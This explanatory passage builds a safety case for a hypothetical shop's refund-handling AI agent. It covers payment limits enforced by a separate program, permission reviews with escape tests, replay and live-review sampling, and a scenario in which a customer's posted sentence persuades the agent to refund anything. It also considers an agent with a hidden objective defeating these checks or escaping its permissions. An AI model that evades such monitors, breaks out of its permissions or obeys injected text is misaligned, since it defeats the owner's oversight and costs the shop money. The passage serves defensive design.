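A hypothetical online shop wants an agent to handle about 100 refund requests a day. The shop makes two specific claims about the agent, because a general claim that it is safe would be useless. The first is that the agent follows the shop's refund policy in all but one decision in 1,000. The second is that it can never pay out more than £100 on one order or £5,000 in a day.

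| Sub-claim | Evidence | Could a hidden objective defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stay within the limits and go only to the card that paid | Proof of the rules in a separate payment program | No, as long as the agent can't alter that program |
| The agent can read orders and request refunds, but do nothing else | Review of its permissions; attempts to break out by people and by other AI agents | Yes, if it finds a weakness that the testers missed |
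| No more than one decision in 1,000 breaks the policy | 3,000 past requests without an error; checks on live decisions | Yes, though staff could see the bad decisions |
| The evidence applies to the model in use | A fixed model version; repeated tests after any change | Not directly |

The payment program is a run-time monitor that only has to compare a few numbers, and it works the same way whether the agent is honest, confused or manipulated by a customer. AISI's escape tests are a reason to keep the program on a separate computer for which the agent has no password.

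The third sub-claim depends on the agent's judgement. A run of 3,000 realistic requests without an error would support the sub-claim with 95% confidence, by the rule for a clean record. Testers can replay a month of real requests with a payment tool that only records what the agent would have paid, which gives the agent few clues that it is being tested. Replaying requests has the same drawback as replaying a recorded drive, because a customer from last month can't answer the agent's questions.

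Checks on live decisions avoid both problems. Staff who review 50 randomly chosen decisions a day will have reviewed 3,000 after two months. Wrongly refused refunds count as errors too, since otherwise an agent that refused every refund would pass.

An error rate can change overnight when customers are trying to cheat. One might discover a sentence that persuades the agent to refund anything, then post it online. If five of a day's 100 decisions are fraudulent and staff review half of the 100, they have about a 1 in 32 chance of missing all five, so they would probably discover the trick quickly. If they stop the agent by the end of the following day, the shop loses at most £10,000. The owner can decide whether that loss is tolerable without knowing anything about the model's objectives.

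The shop is unlikely to have access to the internals of a model it rents, but its supplier could run a probe to detect requests that push the agent to break the policy, and send those requests to staff. That would reduce losses within the limits, but the limits wouldn't depend on the probe.

The case covers this agent with these permissions. If the shop later lets it email customers, it could leak an address or promise a refund that the payment program would block, and it could cost the shop more than £10,000. The shop would need new limits and new tests for email. If an agent must browse the internet and write its own software to be useful, it may be impossible to set limits that contain the harm and still let it work.
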